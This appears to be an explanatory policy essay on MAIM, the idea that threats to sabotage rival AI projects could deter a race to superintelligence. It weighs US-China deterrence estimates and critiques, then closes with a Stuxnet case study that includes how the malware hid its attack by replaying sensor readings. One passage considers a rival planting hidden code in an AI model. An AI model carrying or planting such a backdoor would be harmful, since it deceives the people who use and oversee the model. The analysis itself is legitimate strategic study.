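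The most hopeful argument for MAIM is that threats could lead to agreements. States are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into their data centers without a strong reason, but fear of sabotage could make each side want to show that its projects were harmless and check that the other's were too. The ability to sabotage would also provide a way to stop violators, which an agreement would need. The later stages of this process would look much like the treaty that MIRI proposed, but MIRI wants a halt first, while MAIM's proponents expect states to start with threats and work toward verification.

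### Delaney's estimate

Delaney restates the descriptive claim as three claims about the United States and China and gives a probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

| Claim | Probability | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
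|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China cannot trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China fears escalation, and may hope to catch up |
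| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% | Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may refuse to look weak or think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the probabilities gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

so Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. The claims don't have to be independent for this to be valid, because each of the later probabilities assumes that the earlier claims are true.

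The other 75 percent covers three outcomes. Delaney's figures imply a 30 percent chance that China doesn't fear disempowerment, a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to carry out effective attacks, and about a 17 percent chance that it attacks effectively but the United States does not back down. So if China attacks effectively, the United States backs down in about three cases out of five. Defiance would not always lead to war. The United States might instead move the work underground or spread a training run over many sites.

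If China were certain to fear disempowerment, the total would rise to 36 percent. Certainty about either China's willingness to attack or America's response would raise it to 42 percent, so those two claims could change the total slightly more.

The largest doubt about the first claim is whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Delaney thinks that disabling every Chinese weapon before any could be launched would be very hard, even for an early superintelligence. Fearon argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Stokes thinks that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical power. But China would act on its beliefs, even if they were mistaken. Delaney's 70 percent is based largely on his expectation that Chinese leaders will understand AI much better as it advances,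 and he allows that they may still dismiss talk of total dominance as futuristic.

China's fear of escalation is the strongest reason to doubt the second claim. Delaney finds the strategic logic for sabotage strong, but thinks it would be psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. States already use cyberattacks routinely, but missile strikes on a nuclear power's civilian data centers would be unprecedented. Starting would be easier if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. China might also decide to wait if it thought it could copy or steal American advances quickly enough.

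The third claim depends a good deal on what China does with its own AI program. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate. If China offered to accept the same limits, American leaders could present a slowdown as a safety agreement. They might even say they were stopping because of their own safety concerns, instead of admitting that they had responded to threats.

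These numbers are one researcher's judgments, and they leave out part of what MAIM is meant to achieve. The second claim requires China to carry out damaging attacks. If the United States expected those attacks and never raced, deterrence would have worked without any sabotage, but the calculation has no clear place for this outcome. A six-month delay, however, falls well short of a stable regime. Delaney treats whether MAIM could last for years as a separate question, and thinks the answer depends on verification.

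He gives no probability for the claim that governments should pursue MAIM, because people can reasonably disagree about how to value the outcomes. Suppose a future where the United States alone controls superintelligence is worth 100, one where it shares control with China is worth 90, and nuclear war and loss of control are each worth 0. If a race gives a 50 percent chance of keeping control, it is worth 50. If a joint slowdown raises that chance to 70 percent, it is worth 63. Threatening sabotage is then the better choice if it produces the slowdown and its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 21 percent. If the slowdown raised the chance of control only to 60 percent, the limit would fall to about 7 percent. The example assumes that racing carries no risk of war, an assumption Hendrycks and Khoja would reject.

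People who weigh these considerations differently will want opposite policies. Delaney suggests that a supporter of racing should harden data centers and commit the United States to severe retaliation for sabotage, while a supporter of MAIM should avoid the strongest security and make China more aware of the risks. Both have reason to fund research on verification and on making AI safe.

### The idea in American policy debate

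A few months before MAIM appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project (*Chapter 3: U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). Hendrycks and colleagues argued that such a crash program would alarm rivals and invite them to sabotage it.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AI crisis. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This fits the first step of the argument for MAIM, although people in an exercise risk nothing by recommending force. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026),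 proposes making the United States more resilient and better able to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. This would reduce the need to stop a rival's project.

Stokes's CNAS report, published on August 27, 2026, brought the idea of intervening against a rival's AI project to a much wider audience. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. One of his nine recommendations is that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Neither the executive summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing.

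*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing in the report that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also notes that conventional weapons could destroy data centers. But he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* on the French technology site Developpez.com.

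Some headlines turned Stokes's report into a call to attack. Collins (2026) attributed the command in his title, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, to Stokes. A headline on the Chinese portal China.com, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), includes the words "reckless in the extreme" and says that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centers. Wilkins's headline is closer to the report, since Stokes does want officials to consider the option. Planning for an attack, even in an exercise, can still worry the target country.

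Stokes's proposal overlaps with MAIM in its methods but has a different aim. He asks how the United States might keep China from getting AGI, and recommends that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. MAIM would require the United States to accept that China could disable American projects too. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where each side could explain what it would regard as a bid for dominance.

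## The case against relying on sabotage threats

A threat of sabotage can prevent a race to superintelligence only if the threatened government believes the threat and fears sabotage more than it wants superintelligence. In a 2025 essay for MIRI, David Abecassis doubts that MAIM would meet these conditions. He agrees with its proponents that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence, but he argues that MAIM's threats come too late in a project and that the sabotage would do too little damage to stop it.

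### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from earlier work and illustrates them with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The conditions look much easier to meet in that case than in a race to superintelligence.

| Condition | Invasion of Taiwan | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | An invasion starts with an attack | A project might get there in small steps |
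| The deterring state can see a crossing | Fleets are hard to hide | The work happens inside computers |
| It can explain the line clearly | Everyone knows what an invasion is | "Fully automated research" has fuzzy edges |
| It is believably able to act | The United States has forces in the region | Sabotage may only delay a project |
| It is believably willing to act | Washington would have to risk war with China | A state would have to risk war over a data center |
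| The threatened cost exceeds the net gain | War and sanctions, against control of an island | Delay, against possible dominance of the world |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Beijing has so far held back | Fear or ambition may overwhelm caution |

The first three conditions concern the red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. In RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that a precise line lets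 an opponent safely go right up to it. A vague line can therefore work, provided the deterring state can see roughly where its rival stands.

MAIM's proponents say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis argues that without inspections, the state may not know when to carry out the threat. The only way out he sees is for the state to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI until its rival lets inspectors in. He calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it. Spies could supply some of the missing information, but the less they learn, the broader the threats would have to be.

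### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and in the exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects without halting them. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raises equally strong doubts about open attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates its argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan to cripple a whole country's AI industry, but MAIM's proponents want to disable one dangerous project, which might occupy only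 a few sites. If the project can move to other data centers, though, the attacker has to be able to reach those too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are very exposed because they have lax security, occupy enormous buildings, and depend on supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block the best AI hardware for "months or years". Losing that hardware would set the projects back seriously, but only temporarily.

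How much delay is enough depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. Chinese sabotage that delayed the United States by four months would leave it ahead, but a delay of eight months would put China ahead and give the United States a reason to attack Chinese projects. If each side delayed the other by the same amount, both would finish later but in the same order. People who want a slower race might welcome that result, but it would give neither government a reason to stop.

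A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could steal a leading American model if it wanted to. But theft would not slow the race or make either side's AI easier to control.

### Threatening with secret weapons

Even a state that could stop a rival's project has to convince the rival that it can. If it describes the software flaw it would use, the rival's engineers will fix the flaw. If it says only that it has a powerful method, the rival has little reason to believe it, because a state with no such method could say the same.

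A state with many methods can afford to give one away. If it has n methods that work or fail independently, each with a chance q of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a state has five independent sabotage methods, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97 percent. If it demonstrates one and loses it, the other four still give it about a 94 percent chance, whereas a state with only one method would drop from 50 percent to zero. The rival cannot tell how many methods remain, but the demonstration is evidence that some do. In practice, methods are rarely independent, because a government that finds one intruder will look for others and may rebuild the whole system.

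A state might also frighten its rival without revealing any method. In RAND's collection, Fearon considers armed forces that suspect hackers have entered their systems. When something breaks, they cannot tell whether the cause was an attack or their own mistake, so they lose confidence in any complex operation. Fearon thinks this could mildly favor peace if it affected both sides about equally. Delaney describes an AI version, in which China plants hidden code in an American model or merely claims to. American officials might then be afraid to use the model for military work. That fear would do more to stop a government from using superintelligence than from building it, and it would fade if the Americans searched thoroughly and became confident that the model contained no hidden code.

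AI may also weaken the threat of cyberattack. Fearon points out that if AGI made hackers much better at breaking into systems, it would presumably also make defenders much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A project near the red line would have some of the best AI in the world for defending itself, so the threat could be weakest when a rival most needed it.

A government can display a missile and still use it later, which is difficult to do with a means of sabotage. The need to make threats believable therefore pushes states toward weapons they can show openly, which are also the ones most likely to start a war.

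### Whether a state would dare

Wildeford and Delaney argue that other threats could deter the saboteur. They say the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders took this threat seriously, they might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's power grid example supports this objection. If a vague nuclear threat has kept hackers from shutting down the grid, it might also keep them from wrecking a major AI project.

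Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous, so a threat to bomb a data center over a training run is hard to take seriously. China's threats are even less credible, according to Delaney, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

China might also prefer to wait and copy American advances. Mueller suggests that its leaders might expect to use AGI better than the Americans, or might doubt that Washington would control AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would have more reason to spy on American projects than to sabotage them.

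Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is the escalation ladder, in which small early attacks show that a state is serious. Abecassis accepts that this could help make the state's resolve credible. Actions are better evidence than speeches, but minor sabotage shows only that a state will take minor risks. A government that has had several unexplained breakdowns still doesn't know whether its rival would bomb a data center. Each small attack may also use up a method that the attacker will need later.

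The country that is behind in the AI race can threaten sabotage most credibly. The leader could threaten to sabotage the attacker's AI program in return, but Mueller, citing the RAND commentary, says that a losing state might happily accept this exchange, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. To deter the attack, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI program. A saboteur that expects to stay hidden is even harder to deter.

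Covert sabotage by a country that is losing the race is therefore quite believable. But Mueller also notes that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may not achieve much. The objection about willingness applies mainly to large attacks, which are the most likely to stop a project.

### A prize too large to deter

If the winner of the race could dominate everyone else, states have a strong reason to stop a rival, but Abecassis points out that they have an equally strong reason to keep going themselves. Suppose a project costs c, success is worth V, and the government thinks its rivals have a probability s of stopping it. If it cares only about the average result, it goes ahead when

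(1 − s)V > c

If success is worth five times what the project costs, sabotage has to work more than 80 percent of the time to deter the project, and if success is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 percent of the time. A government that thinks success would bring permanent security might value it even more highly.

A rival whose sabotage is less reliable must also threaten some other penalty to deter a government. Suppose the project costs 1, the prize is worth 100, and sabotage works half the time. Going ahead is then worth 49 on average, so the government will stop only if it expects more than 49 in harm from the penalty. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that the rival will impose the penalty, the harm must exceed 196, or about twice the value of the prize. A major war could do that much harm, but a trade embargo is unlikely to.

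Abecassis's central argument is that this need for heavier penalties would change MAIM from deterrence by denial, which strategists often consider more stable, to deterrence by punishment. If sabotage can only delay the project, states will have to threaten things outside it. The upper steps of the escalation ladder already include attacks on things unrelated to AI.

According to the RAND commentary, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, halting a program would have "essentially the same costs" as being attacked, because the state loses the program either way. If it continues, it has at least a chance of success. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack, which gives states a reason to hurry.

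But a state may lose less by stopping than by being sabotaged. If it gives up only fully automated research, it can keep its ordinary AI services, while an attack might destroy the data centers that run them. It may also get something in return for stopping, which it would not get if sabotage ended its project. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own program in exchange for an American slowdown. The RAND objection is therefore strong when one state demands that another abandon its whole program, and weaker when both accept a narrow limit that each can check.

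Sabotage threats can more easily meet Hendrycks and Khoja's lower standard for success, which is to steer a rival away from the most dangerous methods. Suppose a government can pursue superintelligence by a fast route worth 100 that uses fully automated research, or a slower route worth 80 that keeps people closely involved. If rivals threaten to sabotage only the fast route, the slower one becomes more attractive once the sabotage has more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding.

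This is the most persuasive of their answers, because the threat has to outweigh only the difference in value between two methods, not the whole prize. But it depends on the slower method being nearly as good. If automated research would make progress ten times faster, a government might think that using the slower method meant losing the race. If it valued the slower method only 5 percent as much as the fast one, sabotage of the fast one would have to work more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. Rivals would also have to know which method the project was using.

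Their remaining answer is that a state that ignores threats has to spend heavily on protection, which reveals its intentions. Protection is expensive, and Delaney notes that the time a country spends defending its projects could allow its rival to catch up. But it is less clear what the spending reveals, because a company might protect a data center against criminals, and a government might protect one because it expects a war over Taiwan. Mueller observes that in such a war either side could attack the other's AI industry for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Rivals could therefore easily mistake ordinary caution for an attempt to gain dominance.

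### How leaders would weigh the risks

Real leaders weigh risk as well as average outcomes. Abecassis thinks this could help MAIM, since many governments dislike a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war, even when the possible gain is enormous. Sabotage that worked much less than 99 percent of the time might still deter a cautious government.

Other features of the race could make governments bolder. Private companies do most of the work, so a government that fears losing can let them continue without deciding to race. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat would be accused of giving in to blackmail. Abecassis doubts that either country is satisfied with its present position, and a dissatisfied state has less to lose by gambling. China wants to equal or surpass the United States in science and technology, and the United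 States might want to use AI to defend its values against a rising China.

Fearon argues in his chapter that a country with AGI would still find it extremely dangerous to invade a nuclear power, or to coerce it on anything it considered vital. If leaders believed this, they would see less to gain by racing, so a smaller threat could deter them. They would also have less reason to risk a war to stop another country. This weakens Abecassis's objection about the size of the prize, but also the main reason to expect sabotage at all.

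### A standoff that rewards the first attack

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Two of these, clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike, matter mainly for retaliation, which MAIM does not depend on. The objection that an attack might fail still applies fully, because MAIM's threat depends on the attack succeeding.

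In a better version of the comparison, Mazarr argues that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, since the other could always strike back. MAIM instead requires each state to be ready to strike first, based on uncertain information about a rival's research. The RAND commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other with near-paranoia.

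Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger. Their reply assumes that states would turn to sabotage anyway. Abecassis asks why, then, the great powers have not yet gone beyond measures such as export controls. They may not be frightened enough to do so.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand harm from AI. These measures are meant to reduce the fear that leads to sabotage. A government that knows roughly what its rival can do and expects to keep up has less reason to attack in a panic.

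The promises are the weakest part. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to settle the matter, and Fearon's commitment problem explains why. A state could try to make its promises harder to break. Delaney mentions that American AI systems could be trained to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. China would still need a way to check that the safeguard existed and that nobody could remove it.

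Mazarr's strategy also relies on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. If he is right, a state may never have to choose between attacking and accepting defeat. He allows that a single sharp threshold could change this. Fully automated research is the obvious candidate, and the choice between his strategy and MAIM depends heavily on how suddenly it would speed up progress.

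Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies less on forecasts because it is meant to avoid disaster however the race unfolds. Sabotage would be less likely to work against a more resilient AI industry, and better defenses against AI-enabled weapons would give the United States less reason to commit sabotage itself.

Resilience has limits as a deterrent. Mueller explains in his chapter for RAND that a country pays for most defenses in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever the country left unprotected. Private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Defenses also do little to discourage an attack that costs almost nothing, because the attacker loses little if it fails. A resilient industry would probably still suffer many cyberattacks, but each would do less damage.

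Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a different reason to value resilience. Writing about accidents and misuse, he argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if the winner suffers more from AI-related disruption. A government that believed this would find second place easier to accept, and so have less reason to sabotage the leader.

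Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative that would keep open the chance of an American victory. The United States would adopt the hardening and threats of retaliation that Delaney suggests for supporters of racing, and would also keep its progress secret. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would make sabotage less likely to work and more dangerous to attempt, but it would also give China a strong reason to fear what the Americans were building.

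### Earlier limits

Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line from automated research to an earlier point, with states setting limits on the production of advanced chips or on how much computing power anyone may gather in one place. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a giant data center more easily than they can judge what a model can do. A violation would also come long before superintelligence, leaving time to investigate and negotiate before anyone considered sabotage. Sabotage would also cause a longer delay, because a state could need years to replace a chip factory.

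Early limits, however, would require countries to give up or postpone some of the ordinary benefits of AI, as Abecassis acknowledges. The United States and China already have large data centers, so a strict limit would be compellence, requiring them to undo something they have done. The RAND objection also gets stronger, since a state would have to give up much more than one dangerous research method.

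Someone would still have to enforce the limits. Abecassis begins his essay with a 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wanted the members of an international agreement to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An earlier red line makes a violation easier to see and leaves more time to respond, but it does not make a government more willing to attack a nuclear power. It might make the government less willing, because the danger would seem further away.

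### To harden or not

Mazarr advises the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, while MAIM's proponents want governments to agree not to do this. Mueller argues that a country cannot make its projects as secure as possible and also reassure its rivals by leaving those projects exposed.

Both sides have a point, because hardening a project makes attacks less tempting once the protection is in place but more tempting while it is being built. A rival that expects sabotage to work 80 percent of the time this year and 20 percent next year has a strong reason to act now.

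Mueller says most measures to protect AI projects should not alarm a rival much, since they add little offensive power. This is true of a data center that runs ordinary services, but if the data center houses a project that could lead to dominance, protecting it takes away the rival's last chance to stop the project.

Mueller points out that leaving AI projects exposed reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to them. American AI projects are large, have many backups and belong to several private companies, so making them vulnerable enough would be hard both physically and politically.

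Some kinds of resilience don't conflict with MAIM. A country could protect its nuclear command systems, power grid and hospitals while leaving its largest AI projects exposed. Its rivals could still stop it from making a bid for dominance, and it would have less to fear if one of them made such a bid. Mueller also sees no drawback in getting better at tracing secret attacks, which would discourage saboteurs who rely on staying hidden. Backups are harder to reconcile with MAIM. A company that keeps a copy of its model at a second site in case of fire also makes the model harder for a foreign government to destroy.

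## How much time cyber sabotage has bought

Supporters and critics of sabotage are both guessing how long it would delay a program. For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant that Stuxnet attacked between about 2007 and 2010. International inspectors visited the plant throughout the attack and published counts of its centrifuges, which is rare for a target of sabotage, but estimates of the delay still range from almost nothing to two years.

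### How Stuxnet worked

The United States and Israel are widely believed to have developed Stuxnet, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran kept the plant's control systems off the internet, so someone had to carry the malware inside. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), a Dutch mole installed it in the fall of 2007. A later version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, so workers could unknowingly bring it in.

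The most detailed account of what the malware did next is *To kill a centrifuge* (The Langner Group, 2013), by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems. He explains that the centrifuges at Natanz were an obsolete European design and broke constantly. Iran coped by building new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke, and by adding a protection system that kept the plant running when some failed. The system used valves to isolate failing centrifuges and to release gas if the pressure rose too high.

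The first version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the plant. It closed valves so that uranium gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, and the rising pressure strained the spinning rotors. It had first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it replayed in a loop during the attack. Control room operators and any automatic alarms received these readings, so the plant seemed to be working properly.

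In 2009 the attackers switched to changing the rotors' speed. The malware made the rotors spin about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. Roughly a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. A rotor shakes as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it. Langner found that Stuxnet stopped the normal control program during these attacks, although many accounts say that it replayed recorded readings here too. Any display of rotor speed would have frozen at the last normal value, and this would have looked right because the speed was supposed to be constant.

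### Why the attackers held back

The pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the malware monitored the machines closely and stopped before that happened. Engineers would have found the cause of such a mass failure fairly easily. Langner infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, often some time after an attack had ended, so that the failures looked like more of the plant's usual trouble.

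He also estimates that destroying every centrifuge in operation would have set Iran's program back by no more than two years, about the same delay he attributes to Stuxnet. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Pakistan still built a bomb after an earthquake wrecked 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear programs, reached a similar view of the pressure attack. Its *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that the malware closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades in a module, one of the large blocks that made up the plant. This could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

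Stuxnet's pressure attack was careful but fragile, because it depended on the exact layout of the cascades. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each one, which would have made the attack useless. The speed attack was simpler but easier to notice. Staff might have heard the rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection. The version of Stuxnet that carried the speed attack also spread through several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which made it look suspicious to anyone who found a copy, as a Belarusian antivirus company did in 2010.

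Langner speculates that by then the attackers cared less about staying hidden, and that some may have seen advantages in being found. Discovery ended the operation, but it also showed the world what American cyber weapons could do. If Langner is right, Stuxnet was useful first as secret sabotage and only after its discovery as a demonstration.

### The damage at Natanz

Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010, according to an analysis of inspectors' records in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). That was 11 to 12 percent of the 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, the plant's peak up to then. These machines normally failed at a rate of up to 10 percent a year, so the plant lost more than a normal year's worth, apparently within a few months.

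Nearly all the visible trouble was in one of the plant's three modules, A26, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each. The inspectors recorded how many cascades were enriching uranium and how many were under vacuum, which usually means they were spinning without uranium.

| Inspection | Cascades enriching in the whole plant | A26: enriching | A26: under vacuum | A26: not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
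| August 12, 2009 | 28 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 31, 2010 | 23 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 28, 2010 | 23 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between November and January, Iran disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of A26's cascades, 1,804 machines in all. The number of cascades enriching uranium across the whole plant fell only from 24 to 23, because most of the disconnected cascades had been spinning without uranium.

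The plant's monthly production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady for many months. Albright and colleagues point out that this was still far below what the machines were designed to produce. After February, the plant also used more uranium gas for each kilogram of product, a sign that it was running less efficiently. In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly stopped enriching altogether without giving a reason. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010), published later that month, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible.

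Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a Washington Post article, describes hundreds of new centrifuges arriving to replace the broken ones, despite sanctions that barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. By February 2011, inspectors were expected to report that production had been steady or slightly higher over the past year.

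It isn't certain that Stuxnet broke the 1,000 machines. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said a software attack had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of Iran's atomic agency said his staff had caught the malware before it did any harm. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had built A26 badly and thought this unlikely, because the older module next to it ran fairly well and badly made machines should have failed sooner. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment Stuxnet was written to attack.

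### From lost machines to lost months

A rough way to turn this damage into a delay is to ask how long the plant would need to make up the lost work:

delay = (idle cascades × months idle) ÷ cascades still enriching

A thousand centrifuges fill about six cascades. If Iran took six months to get replacements running, it lost 6 × 6 = 36 cascade-months of work. The roughly 24 cascades that were enriching throughout this period could do that much work in about a month and a half. This estimate assumes that all cascades work equally well and that the idle ones would otherwise have been enriching.

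Some of the 1,000 centrifuges would have broken anyway. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, a plant of this size loses about 220 centrifuges every three months. If the 1,000 included these ordinary failures, the delay due to Stuxnet falls to about five weeks.

The delay gets longer if operators also shut down machines that still work. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down the whole cascade of 164 and check every machine for signs of sabotage. If ten machines break, operators who stop the whole cascade for a month lose 164 machine-months of work, compared with ten if they stop only the broken machines.

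| What Stuxnet is assumed to have idled, November 2009 to August 2010 | Cascade-months lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 broken centrifuges, for six months | 36 | 1.5 months |
| The A26 cascades that inspectors found not running | About 63 | 2.6 months |
| All 12 A26 cascades that were not enriching | About 120 | 5 months |
| Those 12 and all 18 in the newest module, A28 | About 300 | 12.5 months |

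The second row assumes that the number of stopped cascades changed evenly between inspections. The last two rows are high estimates of Stuxnet's effect, because Iran already had more than 20 cascades installed but not enriching in August 2009, before the worst of the damage. Iran may have left many of them idle for other reasons. The number of cascades that were enriching hardly changed, so it is also reasonable to say that Stuxnet did not delay existing production at all.

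These figures don't easily support a two-year delay. It would mean losing 24 × 24 = 576 cascade-months of work, or about 58 cascades sitting idle for the whole ten months, but the plant had only 54. An estimate that high has to include damage before November 2009, which the inspectors' figures don't clearly show, or later delays in expanding the plant.

The length of the delay also depends on how easily Iran could replace the centrifuges it lost. Langner says supply was not a problem for Iran. The Institute disagreed in a February 2011 update, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which said the attack used up part of "a limited supply of centrifuges" and delayed the plant's expansion. If Iran could build only 10,000 centrifuges in all, losing 1,000 would make every later year's work take more than 13 months. If it could easily build more, the loss would matter only until the new ones were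 running.

### Rival estimates

Sanger also reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government were more doubtful, because Iran's production had recovered. The officials may have known about damage the inspectors could not see. They also had a reason to make the operation sound successful, and Langner notes how eager some of them were to talk about it. His own estimate of two years is close to theirs, but he did not think people would remember Stuxnet "as a significant blow against the Iranian nuclear program".

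The Institute took a middle position. It said in its 2011 update that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not stopped it "or even delay[ed] the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. This account fits the inspectors' figures best. It also means that the size of the delay depends on the goal being measured. Stuxnet did little to delay Iran's next ton of low-enriched uranium, though it may have considerably delayed a plant large enough to make a bomb's worth quickly.

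The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the Stuxnet attack was harder to carry out and achieved less than people assumed. He concluded that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because an attack this complex needs so much expertise and preparation. Many writers had expected cyber weapons to help weak states instead.

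Stuxnet took about four years to do the damage that inspectors noticed, which is a long time to wait for a delay of somewhere between a few weeks and two years. Zero Day reports that the developers were setting up servers to communicate with the malware in November 2005 and showed President George W. Bush the results of a test early in 2006. Stuxnet reached Iran in the fall of 2007, and the damage came about two years later. The United States could easily afford the operation, but if a saboteur began work only after discovering a secret AI project, the project might finish before the attack was ready.

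In the announcement of a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay presented Stuxnet as one part of a two-decade series of secret campaigns. Delays from several operations can add up, including those caused by the faulty parts that Western agencies had already slipped into Iran's supplies, which makes it even harder to say how much of the total delay Stuxnet caused.

Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in 2013 that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarizes her argument that the malware revealed weaknesses Iran might otherwise never have found. After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to a higher level than before. Intelligence agencies replied that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

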